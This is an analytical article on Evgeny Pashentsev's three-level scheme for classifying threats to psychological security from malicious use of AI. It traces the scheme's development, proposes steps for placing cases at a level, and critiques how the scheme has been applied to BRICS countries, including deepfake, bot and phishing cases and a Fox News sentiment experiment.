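# Pashentsev's three levels of threat to psychological security from malicious use of AI

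## Where the scheme came from and what it sorts

Pashentsev's three-level scheme classifies threats to people's psychological security from the malicious use of artificial intelligence. At the first level, someone spreads a deliberately false picture of AI itself. At the second level, someone uses AI maliciously for another purpose, such as theft or sabotage, but also leaves people frightened or disoriented. At the third level, the main purpose is to influence people's minds. Pashentsev and several co-authors developed the scheme in Russia around 2020. Since then, they have mostly applied it to the BRICS countries, a group that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded and that South Africa and others later joined.

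Evgeny Pashentsev holds a Russian higher doctorate in history and writes mainly about psychological warfare and strategic communication. A conference programme of the Diplomatic Academy of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia lists him as chief researcher at the academy and at St. Petersburg State University. He has also directed the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, the Moscow body that published his expert surveys and his report on the BRICS countries. His most frequent co-author is the political scientist Darya Bazarkina. His writing is not politically neutral. In a column on his 2022 survey, he blames the war in Ukraine on "NATO's aggressive advance to the East". That view influences the choice of examples, but one can use the scheme without sharing it.

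### The concepts underneath

Pashentsev (2021), in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defines malicious use of AI as "an intentional antisocial action, whether in explicit or implicit form". The possible culprits he lists include lone criminals, criminal organizations, corrupt officials, financial and commercial firms, media, terrorists and neo-fascists. Because the definition requires intent, it excludes a chatbot that frightens people through its developers' carelessness. "Antisocial" is harder to apply because it requires a judgement about someone's purposes, and the definition leaves open who makes it. Pashentsev does rule out blaming the technology. In a February 2019 talk, published by the Latin American news agency ALAI as *Artificial Intelligence and challenges to international psychological security in Internet*, he attributed every threat he listed to the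 "egoistic interests and bad will" of reactionary groups.

The idea of psychological security is older than the scheme. Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, start from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that once people have met their basic physiological needs, their main need becomes security, meaning protection, stability, good health and confidence about the future. They then cite two Russian authors, Grachev and Barishpolets. In 1998, Grachev defined psychological security as the protection of the individual, group and public psyche from information factors that cause dysfunctional social processes. In 2013, Barishpolets described national psychological security as the protection of citizens, social groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences. Between Maslow and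 Barishpolets, the concept shifted from something a person feels to something a state protects, and Pashentsev mostly uses the second sense.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev found no existing definition of international psychological security, so they wrote one. They define it as the protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences that come with international development. These influences include targeted efforts by states, non-state groups and supranational bodies to destabilize the international situation for competitive advantage. The destabilization may be partial or complete, local or global, short-term or long-term, hidden or open. By 2024 the definition no longer included the word "information", with no obvious change in meaning. None of these definitions specifies which influences count as negative, so whoever applies them has to decide.

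In their 2020 article on the BRICS countries, the same two authors also treat psychological security as one part of information security and examine attacks on information infrastructure for their effects on people's minds. This is why the scheme can include a phishing site or a hijacked drone.

### From a list of threats to three levels

Pashentsev dates his first systematic treatment of the subject to November 2018, when he spoke at a round table at the Russian Foreign Ministry. The extracts published in *Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security* do not sort threats into levels. He discussed lie-detecting avatars that an EU project planned to try at border crossings, and programs that forecast civil unrest. He suggested that a hostile actor could use such a forecast to work out how to make the unrest worse, then run the program again to check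 the result. One of the research tasks he set was to list current and future threats, and his talk of February 2019 was more or less such a list.

The 2019 article with Bazarkina put some order into it. They proposed to sort malicious use of AI in five ways:

- by implementability, with four classes: current practices; capabilities that exist but that nobody has yet used in practice; future capabilities that may grow out of current development and research; and unidentified risks, which they call "the unknown in the unknown";
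- by territorial coverage: local, regional or global;
- by degree of damage: insignificant, significant, major or catastrophic;
- by speed of propagation: slow, fast or rapid;
- by form of propagation: open or hidden.

These parameters describe how ready, large, fast and visible an attack is, but not what the attacker wants. In two of the article's examples, terrorists seize the AI system that runs a large city's transport, and someone releases a fake video of an Israeli leader announcing plans to take over the Temple Mount and Al-Aqsa Mosque. Both could be classified as an unused capability with major damage and rapid, open propagation, even though the transport attack kills people directly and the video has an effect only if people believe it.

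A few months later Bazarkina came closer to that distinction. In a talk at a UNESCO conference in Khanty-Mansiysk that June, summarized in ALAI's *Academic events in Russia* (2019), she divided terrorist uses of AI into two groups, one for destroying objects and harming people and the other for propaganda. This is nearly the later division between the second and third levels, though it covers only terrorists. Participants in a follow-up seminar at the Diplomatic Academy called for a working group. Also in 2019, Pashentsev and his colleagues founded Research MUAI (malicious use of AI), an international research group whose members had published over 40 journal articles by late 2021.

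The three levels appear in the 2020 BRICS article. For more on them, Bazarkina and Pashentsev refer to a book chapter of the same year on AI and terrorism, so the chapter is probably the earlier statement. The chapter is easy to cite wrongly because a Russian research database lists it under the volume's three editors, as Bazarkina, Pashentsev and Simons (2020), *AI and Terrorist Threats*, while Pashentsev's 2021 bibliography credits it to him alone.

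The levels could date from 2019. Pashentsev's paper "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Challenging International Psychological Security" appeared that year in the *Proceedings of the European Conference on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Paul Griffiths and Mitt Nowshade Kabir, and its title would suit an early version. However, the BRICS article cites the 2020 chapter for the levels rather than this paper, which is weak evidence that the paper doesn't contain them. 2020 is the safe year to cite, but anyone who needs an exact first date would need to check the 2019 paper, which begins on page 238.

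The older parameters remained in use after the levels were introduced. The BRICS article refers back to the earlier scale of damage, on which the consequences of threats to psychological security can range from a dip in one company's profits to a full-scale war. A case therefore has both a level and a separate severity. The article leaves a more complete classification to future research.

### What changed between 2020 and 2024

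The next full treatment of the scheme is chapter 2 (pages 23 to 46) of *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), which has 23 contributors from 11 countries. Pashentsev restated the scheme in April 2024 in his introduction to *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting. He refers readers to the *Handbook* for the details.

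The first level changed most. In 2020 it covered only a false negative image of AI, meaning artificially stirred-up fear that slows the technology's introduction and causes social and political tension. The 2024 version keeps this and adds inflated expectations. Someone can use hype to disorient the public, companies and authorities, which may lead to bad decisions, disappointment and conflict. Pashentsev also mentions a collapse in the value of high-tech companies.

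This is an improvement. Under the 2020 wording, only people who disparaged AI could pose a first-level threat, which left out companies that knowingly oversold their products. The later wording also puts more weight on intent. In the 2020 version, reactionary forces and terrorists could "take advantage" of the fear, which could include fear they had not started, although "artificially induced" already suggested that someone had caused it. In the 2024 version, the level consists of deliberately distorted interpretations of AI's development for the benefit of antisocial groups.

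At the second level, only the examples changed. Drones and cyberattacks on infrastructure stayed on the short list, cryptocurrency manipulation was removed, and the repurposing of commercial AI systems and covert interference with decision-making were added. The third level was called the "highest" from the start, but the 2024 text gives a fuller reason, which is that if an attacker had reliable psychological control over an enemy, the other two levels would become auxiliary. The rank therefore reflects what the third level might one day make possible. A third-level case does not necessarily do more harm than a second-level one, and Pashentsev allows that the lower levels could be catastrophic too.

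The first level is most simply understood as lies about AI, and the other two as harm done with it. Every version of the scheme has been presented as a classification of threats from the malicious use of AI, even though a first-level threat need not involve any use of AI, as Pashentsev points out. For example, a newspaper campaign of invented stories about robots would qualify.

The Center published a Russian edition of the report in June 2024, *Злонамеренное использование ИИ и вызовы информационно-психологической безопасности в странах БРИКС* (2024). Its title uses "information-psychological security" where the English has "psychological security", a useful term when searching for Russian sources. Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues published a separate journal article the same year, *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China* (2024). The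 latest full statement of the scheme seems to be Pashentsev's article about the April report, *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, published by the Russian International Affairs Council. It repeats the 2024 wording almost unchanged and adds forecasts. No restatement from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced, so the 2024 wording is the one to use.

### Why three levels, and on what basis

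Pashentsev says he devised the scheme because researchers had been studying the tools one at a time. He writes in the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report that analyzing deepfakes, bots and predictive analytics separately "does not take into account the synergy of such an impact" and gives no systematic idea of how the risk to a country or to the international system is growing. For example, someone who studies only a fake video would miss the bots that make it look popular and the predictive analytics that help pick the week to release it.

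That is a good argument for looking at the tools together, but a weaker one for these three levels in particular. The scheme has room for campaigns that work at several levels at once, but no procedure for estimating how much the bots add to the video. Under the scheme, analysts should look for joint effects, but they need other methods to measure them, so citing it as an analysis of synergy overstates what it offers.

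The scheme is based on expert judgement. In 2019, Bazarkina and Pashentsev described their methods as system analysis, scenario analysis and case analysis, with historical analogies meant to make the assessments more objective. The 2020 article uses much the same methods and relies on open sources. These are normal ways to build a typology in political science, but they do not show whether two analysts working separately would put the same case at the same level.

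The group's expert surveys do not fill that gap. For the 2021 survey, Pashentsev invited 58 specialists, and 19 experts from ten countries answered. In 2022, 25 experts from twelve countries took part. None of the thirteen questions in 2021 uses the three levels. "Level" there means degree. When asked how much malicious use of AI raises the level of threat today, ten experts answered "noticeably", five "strongly" and four "only slightly". Pashentsev does not use the three levels in his column on the 2022 survey either. The surveys are evidence that a small group of specialists, some of whom he already knew, take the problem seriously.

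### Sorting by aim instead of by domain

The best-known alternative, published two years earlier, is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a report by researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. It sorts threats by the domain in which the harm occurs, which the World Economic Forum's summary (2018) lists as physical, digital and political. Pashentsev and Bazarkina took several of their 2019 examples from the report, including drones that deliver explosives, but they complained about the coverage of existing research. In the final document of the June 2019 seminar, ALAI's *International psychological security* (2019), the participants wrote that this research had touched only on the political, digital, military and physical aspects of malicious use, and even those insufficiently.

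In his 2024 introduction, Pashentsev describes terrorists using a drone to attack civilians. An analyst who sorts threats by domain would class this as a physical attack. Pashentsev puts it at the second level because he treats the panic and shock that follow as a side effect. If the terrorists accompany the attack with a broad information campaign, also with the help of AI, the analyst would keep the drone attack under physical and add a second entry, under political, for the campaign. Pashentsev would move the whole operation to the third level.

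Sorting by aim gives a single description of the operation, centred on the public's reaction. A government that classes the drone as "physical" and the videos as "political" may hand them to two agencies, and neither may notice that the explosion was meant to make the videos frightening. If officials treat the case as third-level, they have a reason to plan what they will tell the public as carefully as they plan the defence against drones. Sorting by aim also covers first-level threats, which don't fit naturally into a classification of AI uses because they don't require anyone to use AI.

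The drawback of sorting by aim is that an aim is harder to observe than a domain. Anyone can see on the day that a drone has hit a building, but whether the attackers mainly wanted the deaths or the fear has to be inferred. Terrorism is also an awkward example, because on most accounts its purpose is to cause fear. By that reasoning, the drone attack belongs at the third level even without any videos. Pashentsev's placement works only if one treats the physical attack as the main goal until some further sign, here the information campaign, gives reason to conclude that the real target is the public's state of mind.

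## How to place a case at a level

Pashentsev describes the three levels but gives no test for choosing between them. The order of questions below is reconstructed from his texts, mostly from 2021 to 2024.

1. Did someone act intentionally and for an antisocial purpose? If not, the case falls outside the scheme.
2. Does the harm come from a false account of AI, rather than from AI itself? If so, the threat is first-level.
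3. If the culprit used AI, was the main aim something other than people's minds, such as money, data or physical damage? If so, the threat is second-level.
4. Was the main aim to influence people's minds or harm them psychologically? If so, the threat is third-level.
5. Does the campaign work at more than one level? If so, it is a combined threat, and each part needs its own answer.

### Checking for intent

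Step 1 removes some cases that Pashentsev himself discusses under the third level. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report, he describes pictures of Donald Trump's arrest that Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative outlet Bellingcat, made with an AI image generator in March 2023. Within two days, people had viewed the posts nearly five million times. But Higgins wrote that he was making pictures while he waited for the real arrest, so it's hard to find an antisocial purpose. Such a purpose would be easier to find if someone had reposted the pictures as news.

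In another of his examples, people in Gabon mistook a genuine video of President Ali Bongo for a deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or voice that passes for real). Pashentsev treats this mistake as the cause of the failed coup of January 2019. Nobody had used AI, and nobody had lied unless they knew the deepfake story was false.

The 2022 presidential election in South Korea is harder to place. Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign openly used a deepfake avatar of him to joke with young voters and sometimes to deflect attention from his past scandals with humour. Pashentsev says only that this may have been an early form of a dangerous kind of manipulation. Whether it was antisocial depends on what one considers acceptable in a campaign, so anyone placing the case should give a reason for their answer to step 1.

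### First level: a false account of AI

Pashentsev gives two examples of the frightening kind of first-level threat: stories that robots and AI will soon force everyone out of work, and stories that workers will become slaves of AI. Such stories do harm by making people resist the technology. Hype is also harmful, because it leads people to expect too much of AI.

A gloomy or enthusiastic message is not enough to place a case at the first level. Pashentsev expects unemployment to get much worse as AI improves and becomes cheaper, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Neither forecast is a first-level threat unless the forecaster knew it was false and spread it for someone's gain. A market can also overheat and crash because many people were honestly too optimistic. Pashentsev calls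 such a collapse "natural", and the scheme covers only people who feed the optimism on purpose.

One case that Pashentsev and two co-authors placed at the first level does not easily pass this test. *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko, 2023) discusses the Moscow metro's facial recognition payment system, which less than 2% of Muscovites had joined after a year and a half of full operation. The article attributes part of the distrust of the system to opponents of technological progress and human rights activists, who believe that such systems are meant to give the government and companies control over citizens. It calls this a vivid example of a first-level threat. But by the article's own account, the activists believe what they say. It also warns that criminals could steal biometric data and use it for blackmail,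 so distrust of the system is not plainly irrational. Without evidence that the campaigners knew their claims to be false, this is a public dispute about AI and not a first-level threat.

### Second level: harm to something other than minds

The second level includes drones and cyberattacks on infrastructure. In their article on China, Pashentsev and colleagues add the harmful use of commercial AI systems and the theft of personal data.

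Turning a commercial system to harmful ends requires no skill in building AI. Bazarkina and Pashentsev give the example of attackers using a drone or self-driving vehicle to deliver explosives or cause a crash. They expect a series of disasters to do more psychological damage, especially if celebrities are among the victims, because the media would spread the alarm internationally. They also mention DeepLocker, a demonstration program from IBM Research that conceals its malicious purpose until it reaches a particular victim. If attackers used similar software to take over a city's transport system, there would be no warning, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev think the panic could make further hostile acts easier.

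The psychological effect can also be delayed. Pashentsev includes the hidden modification of decisions at this level. If an attacker secretly alters the output of an AI system that officials rely on, people won't be frightened until someone discovers the change. The discovery may then lead to a loss of trust in the system rather than panic.

### Third level: AI aimed at minds

At the third level, AI helps the culprit make a message, spread it or choose who receives it. Deepfakes are the most familiar example. In May 2023, several verified Twitter accounts shared a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, and one of them falsely claimed a connection with Bloomberg News. The stock market dipped briefly before local officials confirmed that there had been no explosion. Pashentsev discusses the case under the third level, which is right if whoever made the image meant people to believe it.

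Bots can influence people without a convincing fake. Bazarkina and Pashentsev rely on agenda setting, which is the principle that the more often people see certain content, the more important they think it is. An operator with thousands of automated accounts can therefore make a minor scandal look like the main issue of an election, even if every post about it is true. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also cite an estimate that bots produced over half of all online traffic in 2016, but that figure includes harmless bots such as search-engine crawlers.

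Covert perception management means steering how an audience sees events without its knowledge. Sentiment analysis software helps by looking for emotionally loaded words in blogs, forums and polls and inferring what the writers think of a subject. A campaigner could use the results to find the angriest group, write messages for it and measure its reaction. Forecasting programs could help with the timing. Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe one called EMBERS, which an American intelligence research agency launched in 2012. It processed about five million messages a day and predicted the date, place and type of civil unrest, and who would protest.

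*The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* also covers affective computing, software that detects and responds to emotions. Two of the experts who answered Pashentsev's 2021 survey, Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, worry about systems that read emotions from voices, faces and body sensors, but they say the methods are weak and the claims of accuracy suspect. A campaign that relied on such readings might often misjudge its audience. It would still be third-level, because the level depends on what the campaign aims to do, not on whether it succeeds.

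### Fraud and other borderline threats

Fraud is hard to place using steps 3 and 4, since the thief wants money but can get it only by deceiving someone. For example, an employee might receive a video call from a deepfake of the company's director and transfer money as instructed. Pashentsev treats such deepfakes as a borderline threat, between the second and third levels, because they have a short-term effect on specific people in a specific situation. A case belongs at the third level when someone uses deepfakes to shape the reactions of a mass audience. In his column on the 2022 survey, Pashentsev notes that criminals had already used deepfakes several times to trick companies into sending money. He also cites an FBI warning of June 2022 about people who use deepfakes to apply for sensitive jobs, which could give them access to company networks and data. Such applications would be borderline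 for the same reason.

The number of people deceived and the duration of the effect matter as well as the aim, but Pashentsev does not say how many people make a mass audience. In one of the Chinese cases, the size of the audience seems to matter more than the aim. A man in Gansu province used ChatGPT to write a false report that a train had killed nine road workers. Twenty-one accounts published it, and it soon had 15,000 views. According to the police, he was after illegal profit, which by step 3 would make the case second-level, but Pashentsev and colleagues put it at the third level.

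The level assigned to phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal passwords and other data, has varied even more. Pashentsev listed AI phishing among his third-level examples in 2021, and the 2024 article on China treats phishing as borderline. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report of the same year, he discusses FraudGPT and WormGPT, two criminal chatbots that can write phishing emails, under the second level. Researchers who tested WormGPT got it to write an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, which is much the same crime as the deepfake call but uses text instead of video.

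A working rule, which is not Pashentsev's, removes most of this confusion. When both step 3 and step 4 seem to fit, the test is whether the plan would still work if nobody believed anything false. A hacker who breaks into a bank's system gets the money whatever people believe, so the theft is second-level. The deepfake call fails as soon as the employee realizes it is fake. A plan that depends on briefly deceiving a few people is borderline, and one that depends on deceiving a large audience is third-level.

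The rule is consistent with the placement of the Gansu case. It can also be used to place an advertisement that Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko describe but do not assign to a level. In September 2021, fraudsters published a video on Facebook in which a deepfake of Oleg Tinkov, the founder of Tinkoff Bank, urged people to invest. A link led to a form that collected names, email addresses and phone numbers. The fraudsters had a similar motive to the thieves who deceive one employee, but they addressed anyone who came across the page, so the advertisement is third-level.

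### Threats that move or combine

In an example from 2020, thieves use AI to steal a large sum from a bank. The threat is second-level, even though customers panic when they learn their money is gone. If the thieves also use AI to run a wide information campaign, the threat rises to the third level. They might, for example, flood social media with fake reports that other banks are about to fail. The bank has lost the same amount, but the thieves are now trying to cause panic. The terrorist drone attack moves up to the third level for the same reason.

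Pashentsev does not say how to classify the bank theft if the campaign doesn't use AI. He defines the third level as malicious use of AI aimed at minds, so on the stricter reading, leaflets or human-written posts would leave the theft at the second level. A brief claim of responsibility probably wouldn't raise it to the third level either, because his examples require a broad campaign.

Pashentsev describes some threats as rising to the third level and others as combined. His fullest example of a combined threat, in the 2021 report, begins with people who exaggerate what an AI product can do and set off a speculative boom, which is a first-level attack. They then attack infrastructure or people physically and run a large psychological campaign with various AI tools, so the case involves all three levels. The safest way to record such a case is to list every level and say which aim dominates.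 The bank theft with the information campaign would be "combined, second and third level, mainly third". If an analyst writes only "third-level", a reader may forget that the bank still has a security hole.

A case's level depends on what someone does, not on the device involved, so a humanoid robot can appear at all three levels. In the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report, Pashentsev puts the fear of a "robot uprising" at the first level. At the second, malicious actors hack robots to manipulate people's reactions, and at the third, a robot gives people false information on a malicious actor's behalf. His second-level example is puzzling, because manipulating reactions is already an attack on minds. His Russian International Affairs Council article has a better one, in which terrorists use humanoids to injure people or damage facilities. One incident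 could involve all three levels. Hackers might make a robot injure someone, present the footage as proof that robots are turning against humans, and use bots to spread it.

The same article describes an avatar that gives a speech on the internet about its life as a slave and asks the audience to help free it. People can hardly hold back their tears, but the speech is somebody's bad joke. Pashentsev discusses it under the third level because AI does the persuading, though it also gives a false picture of AI. If a politician staged the speech to win support, it would be a combined threat at the first and third levels. As a joke, it may not pass step 1.

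### Recording the damage separately

Once a case has a level, its damage needs a separate grade on Bazarkina and Pashentsev's scale, which runs from insignificant to catastrophic. The level depends mainly on what the culprit was trying to do, and the grade depends on how much harm resulted, so a case at any level can have any grade.

The Gansu story was a third-level threat, but its damage was probably insignificant because it got only 15,000 views and an arrest quickly followed. By contrast, Bazarkina and Pashentsev imagine attackers who use autonomous systems to set off nuclear devices in several countries at once. This would be catastrophic, but it is only a second-level threat if the attackers' main aim is destruction.

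The grades have no thresholds. Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not say how many deaths or how much lost money would turn significant damage into major damage, or whether to count all the harm or only the psychological part. Two analysts could easily grade the same blackout differently, so a grade is of little use unless the analyst notes what they counted.

### A recent case: PromptLock

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported discovering PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. Older ransomware follows a fixed script. According to *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), an article from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, PromptLock instead uses a language model to write its own malicious scripts and to decide whether to copy or encrypt the victim's files.

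The case seems to fail at step 1. PromptLock appears to have been a prototype that researchers at New York University built for a study, and there is no known attack with it. The researchers had no antisocial purpose, so PromptLock is evidence of what criminals could do, not a case of malicious use. Journalists who took it for a criminal tool made an honest mistake, so they did not create a first-level threat. A software seller who knew the truth and kept warning customers about "PromptLock attacks" would be spreading a false account of AI for gain, which is a first-level threat.

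Suppose a criminal gang used the same program against a hospital. The answer to step 1 would be yes. The answer to step 2 would be no, because the harm would come from the software, not from a story about it. At step 3, the gang's main aim would be money, and the hospital would be under pressure because its files were locked, not because anyone had deceived it. The attack would therefore be second-level, and step 4 would not apply.

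Step 5 would depend on how the gang got in and what it did next. SINTEF pairs PromptLock with the Human Layer Kill Chain, a framework for attacks that target human psychology as much as technical systems. If the gang had got in by sending one employee an AI-written phishing email, that part would be borderline. If it then used AI to send thousands of patients false messages about their treatment, hoping public fear would force the hospital to pay, the operation would become a combined threat with a third-level part. The damage might be insignificant if the hospital had good backups and restored its files the same day, or major if it had to turn away emergency patients for a week.

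## What the scheme found when applied to countries and forecasts

Pashentsev and his co-authors have applied the scheme to countries in four main publications. In 2020, Bazarkina and Pashentsev looked for threats in China, India and Russia. An article on personal data in Russia followed in 2023, and one on China in 2024. The largest application is the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report of April 2024, which has a chapter on each of ten BRICS countries. In all four, the authors picked cases from public sources and commented on them. Only the China article also includes an experiment. Cases picked this way can show that a threat exists in a country, but not how common it is.

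### Criticism of AI as a first-level threat

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2019, the billionaire George Soros said that AI could help the Chinese government consolidate totalitarian control. His example was a system that monitors citizens and decides what privileges they may have. He also called President Xi Jinping the most dangerous opponent of open societies. Bazarkina and Pashentsev placed this speech at the first level in 2020 because Soros was accusing the state of using AI maliciously against its citizens. Pashentsev and colleagues did the same in their 2024 article on China.

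An accusation is a first-level threat only if it is false and the accuser knows it, and neither article tries to show this. The China chapter of the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report comes closer to an argument in discussing similar accusations about the surveillance of the Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in China. The chapter responds that Chinese police use predictive software regardless of a suspect's ethnicity, and that surveillance in the United States is no less developed. The first claim would count against the accusations if it were supported by evidence, but the accusations could still be true even if the claim about the United States were correct.

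Pashentsev's definition of malicious use covers states, so the Chinese government was the malicious actor if Soros's warning was right, but Soros himself was the threat if he knew it was wrong. An analyst can't tell which is true without finding out what the Chinese government does with AI.

The 2023 article on Russia has the same weakness in its discussion of face payment in the Moscow metro, the only case in the article to which Pashentsev and colleagues assign a level. They add that good government policy can weaken a first-level threat, and cite a poll by the Russian organization VCIOM that found growing trust in AI and awareness of it. The poll may show that Russians were becoming more comfortable with AI, but it doesn't show that government policy was the reason or that anyone had been misleading them before.

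They discuss many other dangers without giving them a level, including stolen biometric data, hacked voice assistants and fraudulent loans taken out in a dead person's name. The article uses the scheme mainly as a checklist. They see it as an advantage that an analyst can use the scheme to look for possible psychological harm from any AI technology, even one that nobody has misused yet.

### The Fox News experiment

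The China article contains the only attempt to measure a first-level threat. Pashentsev and colleagues collected 496 articles that the American channel Fox News published between March 2022 and February 2023. Four searches returned 219 articles on AI and the United States, 143 on AI and China, 17 on AI and Japan, and 117 on AI in general. They then used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify the tone of each article as positive, neutral or negative. The model rated 86% of the articles negative and 14% neutral, and for every country it rated more than 80% negative.

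The authors also looked more closely at coverage of China and listed headlines from over thirty articles. Some warned that China might use AI-guided weapons to invade Taiwan, and others that a pause in AI development would hand power to China. The authors judged the content "extremely biased" and treated it as part of a campaign to discredit Chinese AI.

These results do not establish a first-level threat to China. An accurate report about AI-guided weapons would probably get a negative rating because it would often use words such as "attack" and "threat", while a dishonest advertisement for an AI product would probably get a positive one. Tone ratings therefore can't separate true articles from false ones or show what the writers knew or wanted.

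The comparison between countries weakens the case further. Fox News was also negative about American AI, and nobody would take this as evidence of a Fox News campaign to hold back American industry. The paper attributes the negative tone partly to AI's harm to society, real problems in its development, and the prejudices of much of the American public. It also argues that if even American AI gets bad coverage, kind words about the AI of America's main rival are unlikely. That is reasonable, but neither explanation requires deliberate distortion by Fox News.

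The measurement also has problems. The paper gives RoBERTa's accuracy as up to 94.6%, but that figure is for the original model on various language tasks, and the paper doesn't report checking the model's ratings of these articles against human judgement. For Japan, "over 80%" could mean 14 articles out of 17. The paper gives no exact figure for each country, so readers can't tell whether the articles on China were more negative than the rest. It also doesn't rate Fox News articles on other subjects, such as crime or the economy, so it can't show whether AI gets worse coverage than they do.

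Pashentsev and colleagues accept that one cannot simply extend results from one channel to all the leading American media, but they then assume that the Fox News coverage reflects a consensus among American elites in favour of confronting China. Articles from a single conservative channel can't support that assumption. A better test would be to check the factual claims in the thirty or so articles on China and, if some proved false, look for evidence that the source had known this and stood to gain.

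### Cases that moved between levels

In 2019 the security company Anomali discovered a website that imitated the email login page of China's Foreign Ministry. The site was part of a wider campaign against Chinese government bodies and state-owned companies, apparently designed to steal officials' passwords. In 2020 Bazarkina and Pashentsev put the site at the second level and said it could rise to the third if the theft of sensitive data became widely known. In the 2024 article, Pashentsev and colleagues describe the site as a borderline threat.

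The later placement is better, since the plan depended on briefly deceiving particular officials. But neither article says that the attackers used AI. If they didn't, this was an ordinary phishing site and does not belong at the second or third level, or between them.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev were more careful about this elsewhere in the 2020 article. When the Russian government announced payments to families with children, about thirty fake websites appeared that invited parents to apply. They noted that there was no information yet that the fraudsters were using AI. Their Russia chapter in the 2024 report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting lists these websites under the second level but omits that caveat. The case needs the caveat restored when it is cited from the report.

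In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said that Google would rank articles from RT and Sputnik, two Russian state-owned news outlets, lower in its search results to fight the spread of disinformation. He said that he opposed censorship but strongly favoured ranking, adding, "It's what we do." RT and Sputnik objected that Google had told the US Congress it had found no manipulation of its platform or other violations by RT.

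In 2020 Bazarkina and Pashentsev called Google's lowering of RT in its search rankings "second-level or higher" malicious use of AI. In 2024 they put it at the third level. If it was malicious, the third level is right, because the purpose of changing a search ranking is to change what people read. It is harder to decide whether it was malicious. RT's objection is a reason to doubt that Google had good grounds, but a company can make an unfair decision without an antisocial purpose. Readers who think RT spreads disinformation will see the lower ranking as a defence of psychological security, while those who trust RT will see it as an attack. The scheme can't settle that disagreement, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev support their side only by reporting RT's protest.

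### Russia and India in the 2024 report

The Russia and India chapters can be compared fairly because Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote both. The table lists the main actors and cases they put at each level.

| Level | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|
| First | Media critics of a 2020 law on AI experiments in Moscow; anyone who exploits fear of losing jobs to AI | Anyone who exploits fear of losing jobs to AI |
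| Second | Fraudsters who use phishing, cloned voices and deepfakes; possible hackers of voice assistants and robot dogs | Fraudsters who use phishing, criminal chatbots and fake cryptocurrencies |
| Third | Google; an American campaign group; whoever faked a speech by President Putin; attackers who took over a public-services chatbot | Operators of election bots; makers of deepfakes of politicians, actresses and protesters; possible hackers of voice assistants |

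At the first level, both chapters mostly describe people's fears about AI rather than lies about it. In a Russian survey of more than 2,000 people, 58% were afraid that AI might take their jobs, as were 74% of Indian employees in a Microsoft survey. The India chapter also describes the anger at Suumit Shah, founder of the company Dukaan, over his own announcement that a chatbot had replaced 90% of his support staff. Such fears would help someone who wanted to spread false stories about AI, but neither chapter identifies anyone who exploited them in this way.

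The second level consists mostly of fraud, and some of it may not involve AI. One Russian example is a Telegram bot whose owners claimed it ran on ChatGPT and could find leaked intimate photographs of anyone. Users paid 399 roubles for access and got nothing. The fraud needed only a false claim about what an AI system could do, so it is a better candidate for the first level. The main Indian example of cryptocurrency fraud is an invented currency called Morris Coin, which cost victims in Kerala about 200 million dollars. The authors do not mention any use of AI in it.

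The countries differ most at the third level. In the Russia chapter, the most prominent culprits are foreign. Besides Google, they include RepresentUs, an American group that made deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un in 2020. In the videos, the two leaders told Americans that nobody needed to interfere in US elections, because Americans would destroy their democracy themselves. The group wanted viewers to check their voter registration and volunteer at the polls, and each video ended with a notice that the footage was not real. Bazarkina and Pashentsev object that the videos reinforced a stereotype of Putin as a dictator. They may have, but they didn't depend on deceiving anyone, and an appeal to vote is hard to call antisocial.

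A much stronger case dates from June 2023, when radio and television stations in some Russian regions broadcast a fake speech by Putin announcing a mobilization and martial law in three regions. Whoever made it was trying to make a mass audience believe something frightening and false, the kind of deception the third level covers.

Most of the Indian cases are domestic. During the 2019 election campaign, bots flooded Twitter with slogans both for and against Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In May 2023, police in Delhi detained wrestlers who were demanding an investigation into sexual harassment. Two of them posted a photograph of themselves looking grim in a police van, and someone circulated an altered version in which they were smiling. In 2020, the Bharatiya Janata Party used deepfakes of one of its leaders, Manoj Tiwari, to address voters in languages other than the Hindi of the original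 video. The analysis takes good account of intent here, treating this use as a way round a language barrier and reserving the word "malicious" for later alterations of such videos.

The country chapters are less consistent in how they classify technologies. Hacked voice assistants are a second-level threat in the Russia chapter and a third-level one in the India chapter, with no explanation. The Russia chapter also puts the Oleg Tinkov deepfake advertisement at the second level, although Pashentsev's introduction to the same report places deepfakes for mass audiences at the third.

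Such differences affect the conclusions about whole countries. The India chapter concludes that second- and third-level threats are the most pronounced. In the China chapter, Pashentsev, Bazarkina and two other authors find mainly first- and third-level threats, and no major second-level incident so far. The two chapters classify AI fraud differently, so these findings don't show that China has avoided a problem India has. In the India chapter, AI fraud is the main evidence for the second level. The China chapter counts deepfake fraud as borderline, including a theft in Hong Kong in January 2024, when a finance worker paid out 25 million dollars after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were deepfakes. To compare the two countries, an analyst would have to reclassify all the fraud cases by one rule.

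### How the 2024 forecasts fared

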